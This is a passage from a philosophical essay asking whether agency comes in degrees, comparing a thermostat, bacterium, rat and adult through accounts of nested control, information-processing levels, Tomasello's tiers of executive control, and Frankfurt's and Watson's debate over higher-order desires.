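# Whether agency comes in degrees: layers of self-reference, selection among futures, and the objections

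## What it means to say that agency comes in degrees

Agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists apply the word to very different things, and some of them hold that one system can have more agency than another. Such a comparison could include four systems. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature. A bacterium swims toward food by changing the rotation of its flagella, the filaments that propel it, as the nutrient concentration rises or falls. A rat that found food down the left arm of a maze yesterday turns left when it reaches the fork again. An adult decides to move abroad within a year, and starts saving money and turning down commitments that would get in the way.

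A thermostat, a bacterium, a rat and an adult human each do something that tends to bring about a particular outcome. Most people would probably call the human more of an agent than the rat and the rat more of an agent than the bacterium, and would hesitate over the thermostat. But "more of an agent" could mean several things, and "agent" has at least two senses.

The word also has a sense broad enough to cover everything, including fire acting on the log it burns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* distinguishes this from what ants do when they build a nest, and both from what people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater. We can set the fire aside here. Building the nest corresponds roughly to a broad sense of agency, and knitting the sweater to a narrow one.

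In the broad sense, agency is the capacity to steer what happens toward some end. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), who work on reinforcement learning, in which computer programs learn from reward, define it in nearly those words in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They find roughly the same notion in biology, complex systems research and parts of philosophy. This sense doesn't require thoughts or plans, so all four systems are at least candidates for agency.

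The narrow sense of agency, used mainly by philosophers of action who follow Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls this the standard conception, on which a being is an agent if and only if it can act intentionally. Acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason, in which the agent has a goal and some view of how to reach it. Unintended acts count too, but only because of something the agent does intentionally. If you intentionally turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar you knew nothing about, alerting him is also something you did. On this conception, the adult is clearly an agent, and the thermostat and the bacterium are not. The rat is contested. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, while other philosophers ascribe them to an animal whenever doing so best explains its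 behaviour.

Neither sense is the correct one. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), by contrast, allows that different fields may need different concepts, but sets aside whatever makes a thermostat or a cell "agent-like" and considers only deliberate choice. Two people who disagree about the bacterium may therefore be using different senses rather than disagreeing about a fact.

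The question of degrees arises mostly for the broad sense of agency, since only in that sense are all four systems candidates. It can also arise within the narrow sense. For example, Michael Bratman distinguishes ordinary intentional action from "full-blown agency", in which a person's standing policies determine which of her desires she will treat as reasons.

### Three conditions for being an agent at all

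Much of the recent discussion starts from a definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*. They set three conditions.

The system must make itself an individual. A desk, a lamp and some papers form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A living cell, by contrast, produces and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues insist on this requirement to avoid a regress. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on.

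It must also be the source of its own activity, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. This turns out to be awkward to pin down, and they reject two obvious attempts. Perhaps an agent supplies the energy for what it does; but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and still flies where it is going. Perhaps changes in the agent come before changes in the environment and predict them; but somebody diving off a cliff and somebody falling off it look much alike, statistically, for nearly the whole descent. Their own answer is that an agent alters the terms on which it and its environment interact. Write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment and Q for the conditions that govern their interaction. Then

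dS/dt = F(S, E; Q) and dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

describe two things that affect each other symmetrically. The asymmetry comes from a further equation,

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q,

which holds only for a limited stretch of time. For that stretch, the system's own state changes some of the conditions. The diver's muscles replace solid ground with free fall, and after that gravity does the rest.

Finally, the activity must answer to a norm that comes from the system itself. The tremors of Parkinson's disease originate in the patient's body, but they are not directed at anything and cannot succeed or fail. A bacterium's swimming can. Without nutrients the reactions that constitute the bacterium run down, so there is something it needs to do whether or not anyone is watching. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

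| Case | An individual? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

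Each condition is necessary, and the three together are sufficient. The kitten meets two of them and the gas meets none, so neither is an agent under this definition. Abel and colleagues therefore read the definition as making agency binary, but add that someone could develop a non-binary version.

The thermostat is not in the table, but it seems easy to classify. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) lists it with the hammer as a device whose function comes from its user or designer, and it does not produce its own casing. It therefore fails the definition, while the bacterium, the rat and the adult all pass. The definition gives no reason to say that any of these three passes by more than the others.

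Under this definition, a system is an agent with respect to a particular interaction, so the kitten that is not an agent while being warmed can be one a minute later when it pounces on a string.

The rest of *Defining Agency* leaves more room for degrees than its definition does. The paper says that norms can be present more strongly or more weakly, and it refers to "higher forms of agency". The bacterium detects only the rise and fall of one chemical. Some insects, birds and mammals use distances and layout, and humans also represent space and time in symbols. This could describe growing agency, or increasingly complicated things that are all agents in the same sense. The definition does not settle which reading is right.

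Agency can have a threshold and still come in degrees. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses a two-stage method to check whether a system meets a minimum and to score it on a list of features. A thermostat gets partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching, but it fails the minimum because it only compares a temperature with a setpoint.

### Four claims that sound alike

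Someone who says that agency is a matter of degree may mean only that its boundary is vague. Amaya makes a claim of this type about free action in *“Free Will” is Vague*, and his account of vagueness also applies to agency. Further inquiry can't settle a borderline case. If a man is borderline bald, for example, examining his scalp more closely won't settle whether he is bald. Amaya argues separately that freedom comes in degrees and that it has no sharp boundary, and he is right to keep the two claims apart, since either can be true without the other. Income comes in degrees, but tax law divides it at exact amounts. It may be indeterminate whether a virus is alive, but nobody concludes that a cat is more alive than an oak. Similarly, if a droplet of reacting chemicals rebuilds part of its membrane and loses the rest, there may be no answer to whether it is an individual in the sense of Barandiaran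 and colleagues. That would make "agent" vague, but it wouldn't help us determine whether the adult has more agency than the rat.

A graded account makes the stronger claim that agency itself varies in amount, even among clear cases. The rat and the adult are both clearly agents in the broad sense, but on this account the adult has more agency. Calosi and Michels (2025), in *Graded Qualities*, distinguish three ways to understand such a claim: the degree may be built into the property, a thing may have the property to a greater or lesser extent, or the degree may derive from several aspects of a multidimensional property. We can't tell from the word "agency" which of these, if any, fits. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and the same is plausible for agency. Agency may come in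 degrees if it is something one can count or measure, but not if it is simply a matter of meeting three conditions.

Agents might also differ in skill or power while their agency stays the same. A bad driver is driving just as much as a good one. The philosopher Alfred Mele similarly holds that people who act from motives they disown still take part in their actions, though defectively. The hard cases are those in which somebody loses the power to act on the world but keeps everything else. People with locked-in syndrome can think and plan but cannot move, except to communicate with their eyes. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, concludes that their agency is diminished, because he counts the ability to affect the world without help as one dimension of agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) suggests instead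 that a brain's capacity for agency does not shrink because the body cannot carry out what the brain intends. Since this is a disagreement about what agency is, anybody who proposes a measure of agency has to take a side.

The remaining claim is that we are more confident that some things are agents than that others are. Suppose you hear scratching behind a wall and think it 60% likely to be a rat and 40% likely to be a loose pipe. The 60% measures your confidence that it is a rat, not how much agency it has. The two are easier to confuse when the number comes from a formal model. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which sets out a framework for assessing consciousness, arrives at 0.000 for a thermostat. For large language models it arrives at 0.397 on an optimist's reading of the evidence and 0.005 on a sceptic's. These are probabilities of being conscious, not degrees of consciousness.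 Confidence also differs from vagueness by Amaya's test, because opening the wall would settle the question about the rat, whereas no investigation would settle the case of a truly borderline droplet.

### Orderings, partial orders and scales

Suppose that agency does vary in amount. It is a further question how much structure the variation has, and hence what comparisons make sense.

All an ordering does is rank everything from less to more. The usual example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. According to *From Ordinality to Quantity*, the step from 7 to 8 is not the same size as the step from 3 to 4. Letters in alphabetical order would give the same information as the numbers.

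In a partial order, some pairs can be unranked. For example, deleting c from a toy system with three internal relations, a, b and c, leaves a system with a and b, while deleting b leaves one with a and c. Both rank below the original because each has only some of its relations, but neither ranks above the other, and they are not tied. López-Díaz and Gershenson order biological organizations by this kind of deletion, and stress that the result is not an evolutionary ladder. Some philosophers doubt that comparative words ever behave this way. In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) argue that whenever a comparative "more F" applies to two things, one is at least as F as the other. If they are right, an apparent inability to rank two systems as agents must have another explanation, such as an ambiguity in "agent".

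A numerical scale shows distances as well as order, and sometimes ratios. On the Celsius scale, the gap between 10° and 20° equals the gap between 20° and 30°. But 20° is not twice as warm as 10°, as Gross points out in *Measurement*, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. On the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero, the same two temperatures are about 283 and 293, a difference of roughly 3.5%. Saying that the adult has more agency than the rat requires only that the two can be ranked, but saying that the adult has twice as much requires a scale with a meaningful zero. A formula that outputs numbers does not by itself supply one.

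### The proposals and their rivals

One proposal is to grade agency by how many layers of control or self-reference a system contains. In nested control, for example, larger structures inside the system direct smaller ones. The other proposal is to grade agency by the range of outcomes a system can select among or bring about. Empowerment, one such measure, expresses this range in bits. At first glance, both proposals rank the thermostat lowest and the adult highest, so we can't tell from the four systems alone which proposal is better.

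There are three alternatives to the idea that agency is a single amount that belongs to the system itself. The first is that agents differ in kind. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle, for example, holds that intentional human action differs in kind from what other animals do. The second, which Abel and colleagues defend, is that any verdict about agency depends on choices the observer makes, starting with where to draw the system's boundary. The third is that agency has several dimensions and no common scale. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) suggests thinking of agency in terms of dimensions that can be more or less developed, and Dung denies that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency.

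## The view that more internal layers make more of an agent

One view measures how much of an agent a system is by counting the levels at which one part of it directs another. On this view, a beetle has more agency than a bacterium because it contains more such levels. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) defend a detailed version based on a theory of goals.

They use "goal-directed" very broadly. Following the philosopher Ernest Nagel, they recognize goal-directed behaviour by its persistence, the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and its plasticity, the tendency to find that path from different starting points. A dung beetle rolling a ball shows both. It heads in a straight line away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal the ball. A stone may turn the beetle back for a moment, but it then resumes its course. It also gets away from the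 pile wherever on it the beetle starts.

The beetle's eyes, neurons and legs make this possible, but the information about which way leads away from the pile is in the polarized light of the sky, not in any of them. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could not find their way. Babcock and McShea call a larger structure of this kind a field, and hold that a thing is goal-directed when a surrounding field steers it. In their view, neither the field nor the thing needs intentions, and even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom.

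Agency requires more than goal-directedness, because the directing field and the thing it directs must both lie inside the system. Suppose two swimmers are moving away from a beach, one dragged out by a rip current and the other swimming out to escape some noisy children. Both are goal-directed in Babcock and McShea's sense, but only the second is acting as an agent in leaving the shore. Babcock and McShea suppose that a large-scale pattern of neural activity in her brain, corresponding to wanting quiet, directs a smaller motor centre, which directs the neurons that drive her muscles.

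"Directs" here means "controls", in a sense taken from Daniel Dennett: A controls B if and only if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. Someone who throws dice starts the events that determine how the dice land but doesn't control the numbers. So on this account, determinism doesn't threaten agency as long as there is control.

The degree of agency depends on how much of this internal direction a system contains, and Babcock and McShea illustrate this with four diagrams. In the simplest, a gravitational field directs a rock that has no internal levels, so the rock has hardly any agency. In the next, a food gradient directs a bacterium, but a larger structure inside the bacterium also directs a smaller one, so the bacterium is somewhat agential. The third shows a much longer chain of levels, such as the system that guides a beetle away from a dung pile. The last shows several chains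 side by side, such as the same beetle's systems for steering round obstacles, following the smell of dung or mates, growing, and repairing itself. Each of these adds some agency.

The account gives no formula for degrees of agency, and a small example shows why one would be hard to write. Suppose one system has a single chain of six levels, and another has three separate chains of three levels each. A chain of n levels has n − 1 links at which one level directs the next, so the first system is deeper but has only five links, while the second has six. Depth and number of links both count in favour of agency, but without a rule for trading one against the other, the account cannot rank these two systems and gives a partial order at best.

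### The aimless bacterium and the hurricane

Bechtel and Bich (2021) explain in *Grounding cognition* that the bacterium *Escherichia coli* runs forward when all its flagellar motors turn counterclockwise. When one or more turn clockwise, it tumbles and then sets off in a random direction. In a food gradient, the runs last longer while the concentration is rising, so the bacterium drifts toward the food. Without a gradient, it keeps running and tumbling but doesn't drift in any particular direction.

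Babcock and McShea conclude that the bacterium has more agency when there is no gradient, because nothing outside is steering it and the structures inside it have all the control. By the same reasoning, a beetle that cannot see the sky has more agency than one walking in a straight line.

As Fulda reports in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio take the goal of an agent's activity to be the maintenance of its whole organization. Babcock and McShea therefore expect the two to disagree with them and probably not call the aimless swimming agential, because the swimming machinery is running but is not helping to keep the bacterium alive at that moment. This inference is not secure, because a bacterium also finds new gradients by wandering. If searching counts as a contribution to self-maintenance, Moreno and Mossio could call the swimming agency.

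Babcock and McShea's measure of agency ranks a lost organism above one that is feeding itself. One might object that this shows the measure is wrong, but they accept the result "not as a bullet we bite but as a virtue we embrace". They argue that agency, like many biological properties, is most useful at some middle value. Organisms do well by surrendering part of their control to the environment. A bacterium that never enters a food gradient, for example, is fully agential but starves.

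That is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that more agency must be better. But the example also shows that the account contains two different measures. The bacterium has exactly the same internal levels inside and outside the gradient, so a count of levels can't explain why its agency changes. What changes is the share of the control that is internal. To see how far the two can diverge, suppose that the bacterium has one internal link and the beetle has ten, and that a gradient or a bright sky adds one external link:

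| System | Internal links | External links | Internal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium in a food gradient | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Bacterium with no gradient | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Beetle guided by the sky | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Counting links gives the beetle far more agency than the bacterium, as Babcock and McShea say it has, but measuring the share gives the starving bacterium more than the beetle. They can avoid the contradiction by using the share only to compare a system with itself, and their repeated qualification "other things being equal" suggests that they would. But they would still need a way to combine the two measures to rank a guided beetle against an unguided one of a simpler species.

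Babcock and McShea conclude that a hurricane has some agency, which is harder to accept. Warm air rising off the ocean drives the storm from outside, and that alone would give it no more agency than the rock. But once the storm is rotating, the rotation shapes a much smaller eye and eye wall within it, so one part of the storm directs another. Fulda notes that Moreno and Mossio's account rules out agency here, because a hurricane organizes itself but lacks the closure of a living cell, whose parts produce and maintain one another. Anyone who agrees with Barandiaran and colleagues that an agent needs a norm of its own will also reject Babcock and McShea's conclusion, since a storm that never forms an eye has not failed at anything.

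Babcock and McShea treat nesting as a heuristic guide to agency. Many levels make a high degree of agency possible and even likely, but a system could have the levels and lack the control, because control is always partial. A leg sometimes fails to do what its owner wants, and a minivan responds to its driver less well than a Porsche. Their view is sensible, but if two systems can have equal nesting and unequal agency, then the degree of agency consists in control, and the number of levels is only evidence of it.

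### Layers of modelling

A hurricane has levels but does not obviously process information about anything. In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) base agency entirely on information processing. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings for use in its later interactions with them.

The modelling can be very modest. It is enough to sort incoming data into categories and then use the result. Merely storing information does not qualify, and neither does a complex internal structure that never interacts with anything outside. Barzegar and colleagues then distinguish three levels, adapted from the physicist Hans Briegel:

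1. The system gives some structure to the data it receives. It might, for example, sort what it touches into food and everything else.
2. Feedback runs among the system's models, so that how it sorts smells can affect how it sorts shapes.
3. The system refers to itself. It stores the patterns of its past inputs and actions, gives them weights, and reacts to a new input partly in the light of that history.

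An extension of the third level covers systems that can construct situations they have never encountered and use them to predict or simulate what would happen next. An agent is more complex when the situations it constructs are more complex.

Agency can also grow within a level, because models differ in complexity. Barzegar and colleagues suggest counting a model's elements, then the relations between pairs of elements, then the relations among triples. A model with four elements has up to six pairs and four triples, while one with five elements has up to ten of each. One system could have an enormous model at the first level while another has a tiny model at the third. As with depth and number in the beetle, the account does not determine which is more of an agent.

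All this variation is above what Barzegar and colleagues call an "agency threshold". An elementary particle is below the threshold because it has no parts to organize information with. Four electrons together could have enough structure to model their environment, and so could be an agent. But Barzegar and colleagues allow that a single electron might qualify if it sorted its interactions by its position and its spin, which they admit is counterintuitive. So a system evidently needs more than one degree of freedom (more than one way in which its state can vary) and has to use them in the right way, but it doesn't need more than one particle. They also say that an atom can be an agent if we regard it as composed of particles, but not if we regard it as a single individual, and they accept that this makes agency depend on perspective.

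Barzegar and colleagues answer three objections. Researchers who study embodied cognition often deny that agents carry an inner copy of the world. Barzegar and colleagues reply that their definition does not require one, only that something in the body or brain varies with outside events and can serve later interaction. Other critics find the definition too thin to capture intentional action. Barzegar and colleagues reply that intentions and perception can enter at higher levels, and that anyone who wants to explain agency naturalistically should not assume them at the lowest level. The third objection, that the definition is too narrow, comes from relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation of quantum theory in which any physical system can be an observer. On this objection, every interacting system could count as an agent. They reply that "agent" would then add nothing to "interacting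 system".

I find the first and last of these replies hard to reconcile. A river's channel varies with the water that has flowed through it, and its shape directs the water that comes next. Barzegar and colleagues mention a river eroding its banks as an example of the loose sense in which agency is everywhere, which they want to leave behind. But the river seems to qualify if variation that affects later interaction is enough for modelling, and if it isn't enough, they need to say what else sorting into categories involves. The thermostat is an easier case because it sorts the room into "too cold" and "warm enough" and acts on the result, so it probably passes the threshold and sits at the first level.

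### Tiers of control in animals

Neither of these accounts comes with an experiment that could show whether a given layer is present. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has proposed a sequence of layers that does. His starting point is a control system like a thermostat, which compares what it senses with a goal and acts to close the gap. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he said that the key variable across types of agent is how much executive control they have, meaning control over their own actions and attention. Tomasello (2024), in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, summarizes the tiers he set out in a 2022 book:

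| Tier | What it adds | Living model | When it emerges in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pursuing a goal by deciding whether or not to act | Lizard | Early infancy |
| Executive | Comparing imagined options, planning, and suppressing the options not chosen | Squirrel | 9 to 12 months |
| Metacognitive | Monitoring and revising one's own decisions | Chimpanzee | 3 to 4 years |

The living animals stand in for the first land vertebrates, the first mammals and the first great apes. Humans also form shared agencies, in which two people or a whole group pursue a goal together, but an individual human has the same three tiers as an ape.

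Evidence for the executive tier comes from situations in which the most tempting response is wrong. If an experimenter hides a toy under a cloth, an eight-month-old will pull the cloth away. But if the infant finds the toy under cloth A and then watches the experimenter put it under a second cloth, B, the infant will often search under A again. Infants reliably search under B only at around 11 months. Infants up to 11 months also tend to reach straight for a toy behind a glass barrier and bang into the glass. On Tomasello's interpretation, a child faced with one cloth only has to decide whether to act, whereas a child faced with two has to hold back one response in favour of another.

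Six-month-olds who have watched two stuffed animals, one behaving more nicely than the other, tend to reach for the nicer one. He doesn't count this as evidence that they are choosing between two options, because an infant may have become attracted to one animal and reached for it on sight, without comparing it with the other.

*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) relies on experiments about uncertainty for the metacognitive tier. Call and Carpenter hid food in one of two opaque tubes. Chimpanzees and orangutans that saw the hiding chose a tube almost immediately, but those that had not seen it bent down to look inside first. They may have known that they did not know where the food was, or they may have been following a simple rule to search whenever they had not seen food.

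Later experiments make the simple rule less plausible. Apes that had heard the food rattle in a tube did not look, and apes that found one tube empty chose the other without checking it. They looked more often when the reward was more valuable. In another study by O'Madagain and colleagues, apes picked the place where they believed the best food was, then received information that cast doubt on that belief. Many went back to check the original place. Tomasello interprets this as reflection on a decision already made.

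Tomasello mentions a different explanation from the philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams, who suggest that the apes may be monitoring feelings such as uncertainty and effort rather than their own thoughts. If so, a feeling of uncertainty might be another input to the executive tier, like a smell or a noise, and explaining the experiments that involve only uncertainty would not require a third tier. The rechecking experiment is harder to explain this way, though a feeling of doubt could also make an ape check again.

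### What counts as one layer

Babcock and McShea count structures that direct smaller structures inside them, Barzegar and colleagues count kinds of information processing, and Tomasello counts processes that regulate other processes. Biologists understand the bacterium's food-seeking mechanism well enough to show how much this difference matters.

Bechtel and Bich describe how a bacterium responds to food. Food molecules bind to receptors in the cell's membrane, which affects a protein called CheA. CheA acts on a second protein, CheY, which in its active form attaches to the base of a flagellar motor and makes it turn clockwise. Two other proteins adjust the receptors so that the stronger the signal is now, the stronger the next one has to be to produce the same effect. The bacterium therefore responds to changes in the concentration of food, not just to the concentration itself.

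The number of layers here depends on how one counts them. Bechtel and Bich group everything except the flagellum into one control mechanism, which gives two levels with one link between them. Counting each stage of the signal (receptor, CheA, CheY, motor, filament) gives five levels and four links. The adjustment of the receptors looks like a reflexive layer, since it regulates the system's own sensitivity based on its recent past. Barzegar and colleagues might put it at their second level, or even count it as a crude case of the third. Tomasello, who told Carroll that bacteria probably have no goals, would leave it off his scale.

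Stages are a particularly poor thing to count, yet Babcock and McShea's beetle example seems to depend on counting them. They trace the beetle's behaviour from the optic lobe of the brain to a region called the central complex, then to slices within that region, and onward. The slices lie within the central complex, but the optic lobe connects to the central complex rather than containing it. At least part of the beetle's depth is therefore the length of a relay. If one neuron in the relay were replaced with two in a row, the second simply repeating the first, the beetle would gain a level without being able to do anything new.

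A stricter criterion is available. The psychologist William Powers, whose work *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* discusses, held that a higher control system acts on a lower one by changing its set point, the value that the lower system tries to maintain. A neuron that only repeats a signal does not do this, so it adds no layer. But consider a thermostat with a timer that lowers the target temperature at night. Write T for the room's temperature and r for the target. There seem to be two layers:

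timer: r = 20° by day and 16° by night;
thermostat: heat if T < r.

But the same device can also be described by a single rule: heat if the temperature is below 20° by day or below 16° by night. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour at every temperature and hour, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether the device has one layer or two.

We could count the layers by opening the device. If we can remove the timer and leave a thermostat that still works at a fixed temperature, there is a good case for two layers. If a single circuit computes the whole rule and no part of it would work as a thermostat by itself, there is a case for one. This seems to me the best defence of counting layers, because the number then depends on how the device is built and how it responds to tampering, not on how we describe it. But it also implies that two devices that behave identically can differ in agency.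 That should bother anyone who thinks agency is a matter of what a system can do, though it may not bother someone who thinks it is a matter of internal organization.

Layers in living things are also hard to count for a reason unrelated to how we describe them. Bechtel and Bich argue that control in organisms rarely forms a pyramid with one controller at the top. Evolution adds controllers piecemeal, much as a programmer patches old code, so several may act on the same mechanism with none above them. They call this a heterarchy. A lower unit may then be two links below one higher unit and four below another, so it has no single depth.

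Feedback loops make layers even harder to count. *Hierarchy or Heterarchy of Mammalian Circadian Timekeepers?* extends the idea of heterarchy to cases in which a controlled mechanism also controls its controller. If A controls B and B controls A, there is no top layer to count from. Treating everything in a loop as one layer could leave the animal with the most feedback with the fewest layers, since brains are full of loops. Barzegar and colleagues, by contrast, hold that feedback is what raises a system from the first level to the second.

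Tomasello's tiers are less exposed to these problems, though not immune to them. He adds a tier only where an animal can do something that the tier below could not produce. But *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) divides agency into five levels, starting with the basic life processes of a single cell. And an apparent choice between two options might be two go-or-don't-go systems that inhibit each other until the stronger one prevails, which is close to what Tomasello suspects of the six-month-old. Better experiments could settle some of these cases. But if a new ability justifies adding a layer, the ability may account for all of the increase in agency. A squirrel that can compare two places to bury a nut has an option that a lizard lacks, and that may be why it is more of an agent, regardless of how many tiers the ability requires.

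## Whether each further layer of reflection adds agency

A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Her attitude to the craving is a reflexive layer, a process by which a system represents, evaluates or regulates its own states. This layer seems more likely to add agency than the relays in a beetle's brain, because it gives her some influence over what moves her. If agency increases with each layer, a desire about that attitude should add still more, and so on. Philosophers have debated such hierarchies of desire for more than fifty years, and their arguments have mostly gone against measuring agency by the number of layers. That measure is more promising for hierarchies of self-models, in which a system predicts how others see it.

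### Frankfurt's persons and wantons

The debate began with Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. In Frankfurt's terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that moves her to act, or would move her if she acted. She has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will.

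Frankfurt needs the term "second-order volition" because people can want a desire without wanting to act on it. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might arrange things so that he can't. He has a second-order desire without the matching volition. Suppose instead that a man wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. He must already have that desire, and he gets what he wants only if it moves him to act.

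Frankfurt calls beings with second-order volitions "persons" and agents that have desires but no second-order volitions "wantons." He counts all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons, along with very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton can be intelligent and deliberate at length about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires prevails.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible:

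| Addict | First-order desires | Desire he wants to win | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | To take the drug and to refrain | To refrain | He takes it against his will |
| Wanton | To take the drug, perhaps also to refrain | Neither | He takes it and has no stake in the outcome |
| Willing | To take the drug | To take it | He takes it freely, though he could not have had a different will |

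The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If the craving faded, he would try to revive it.

Frankfurt distinguishes persons from wantons, but he counts both as agents. He does not rank them by how many orders of desire they have. He allows that someone could form a third-order desire, then a fourth, with only common sense and "a saving fatigue" to stop her. But he calls the tendency to keep going "humanization run wild" and thinks it leads toward the destruction of a person. His view is close to the opposite of a graded account on which every order adds something.

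His essay does allow one difference of degree, in that adults can be more or less wanton depending on how often they act on desires about which they have no second-order volition. Suppose one woman has such volitions in 90 of her last 100 choices and another in only 30. The first is less wanton, though neither has ever had a desire above the second order. Later readings add the idea of grading agency by the number of orders. The addicts are awkward for those readings, because the willing and the unwilling addict each have desires of exactly two orders, but only the willing one acts freely.

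In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) still described humans as apparently the only creatures that can take themselves seriously.

### Why a higher desire needs backing

The unwilling addict says that the craving is not really his. Frankfurt explains this by the second-order volition, through which the addict sides with his desire to refrain. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why that volition should speak for him any more than the craving does. His objection can take the form of a numbered argument:

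1. When a person's desires conflict, the one that is truly her own is the one that a higher-order volition of hers supports.
2. That higher-order volition is itself a desire.
3. A desire is not truly her own, in this special sense, merely because she has it. Otherwise both of the conflicting desires would qualify and there would be nothing to explain.
4. So the higher-order volition needs support as well, and by step 1 the support must come from a volition of a still higher order.
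5. The same reasoning applies to that volition, and to every volition above it.
6. Therefore the series either never ends or stops at a desire that nothing supports. In neither case has a desire gained authority from its height.

Watson asks whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires. Suppose the unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to refrain, but also wants to be the sort of man who follows his cravings. He now has four conflicting desires instead of two, and a conflict at the third order would make six. We cannot tell from the number of desires, however many orders we add, which of them represent his own point of view.

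Someone who grades agency by nested control might reply that a higher layer counts whether or not it has any authority. Babcock and McShea, for example, ask only whether one structure directs another, so a second-order volition that reliably regulates first-order desires would qualify. This reply avoids the regress, but indoctrination is a problem for it. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson points out that the indoctrinated citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. If control is all that counts, the citizens have as many layers as anyone else, and their conditioning may even have made the upper layer more effective.

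Watson's own solution relies on the distinction between what a person desires and what she values, rather than on higher-order desires. What she values is roughly what she would defend, in a calm moment, as part of a good life. A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no good in it, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. Watson argues that people usually ask first which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only afterwards, if at all, which of their desires should move them to act. A judgment about what to do is first-order. Once someone has made it, she will normally want the corresponding desire to move her to act, so the second-order volition follows from the judgment and is not the source of its authority.

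Watson also treats free agency as a matter of degree. A free agent's values determine what she does, and human beings are "only more or less free agents, typically less", because hunger, anger and lust can move them regardless of their values. People vary in how far their motives agree with their values, and two people could differ greatly in this while having the same number of reflexive layers. The weak point is the notion of valuing, which Watson admits is hard to give a nontrivial account of.

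### What Frankfurt's replies concede

Frankfurt anticipated this difficulty in his 1971 essay, which holds that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one of her first-order desires. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by her desire to concentrate on her work can say that the question of whether she wants to want this does not arise. Watson thinks this is either arbitrary or an admission that what matters is commitment rather than the order of a desire. It is true that people can't get rid of a reasonable question just by deciding that nobody needs to ask it.

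The reply is an even stronger objection to measuring agency by counting orders of desire. Frankfurt says a decisive commitment can be described either as implicitly generating an endless series of desires, each confirming the one below, or as removing the point of asking about further orders. He considers the choice between these descriptions relatively unimportant. But the committed man has infinitely many orders of desire on the first description and only two on the second. If that difference is unimportant, the number of orders does not measure his agency.

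*Desires and Beliefs* (Smith and Sayre-McCord, 2014) traces the next stage of the theory to Frankfurt's 1987 essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, which compares settling on a desire to checking a sum. Someone checking a sum could keep going, but she may reasonably stop once she is confident that another check would give the same answer. This is a better reply than the appeal to decisiveness, since it gives her a reason to stop. It also implies that the checks she omits would have added nothing, so a wholehearted person does not become more wholehearted by endorsing her desire at ten orders.

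Frankfurt's later answer, as Smith and Sayre-McCord describe it, is that the agent must be satisfied with her higher-order desire. She is satisfied when she has no urge to change how things stand with her, which is neither a further desire nor a judgment that all is well. The regress stops because the absence of an urge needs no endorsement. But exhaustion and depression can also remove the urge to change. An unwilling addict who gives up the struggle after twenty years may be satisfied in this sense, and few people would conclude that he now governs himself. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, also doubts that the successive answers solve the problem. Even if this one does, it makes the decisive feature a condition of the person's desires taken together, and someone with two orders of desire can meet that condition as well as someone with five.

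### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman agrees with Watson that desires about desires cannot settle what a person really wants. But he thinks Frankfurt was right to look for the answer in the structure of her mind, but relied on the wrong mental states. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Bratman (2000) emphasizes that besides wanting things and reflecting on their wants, people form plans and policies, and see themselves as agents who begin, develop and later complete projects.

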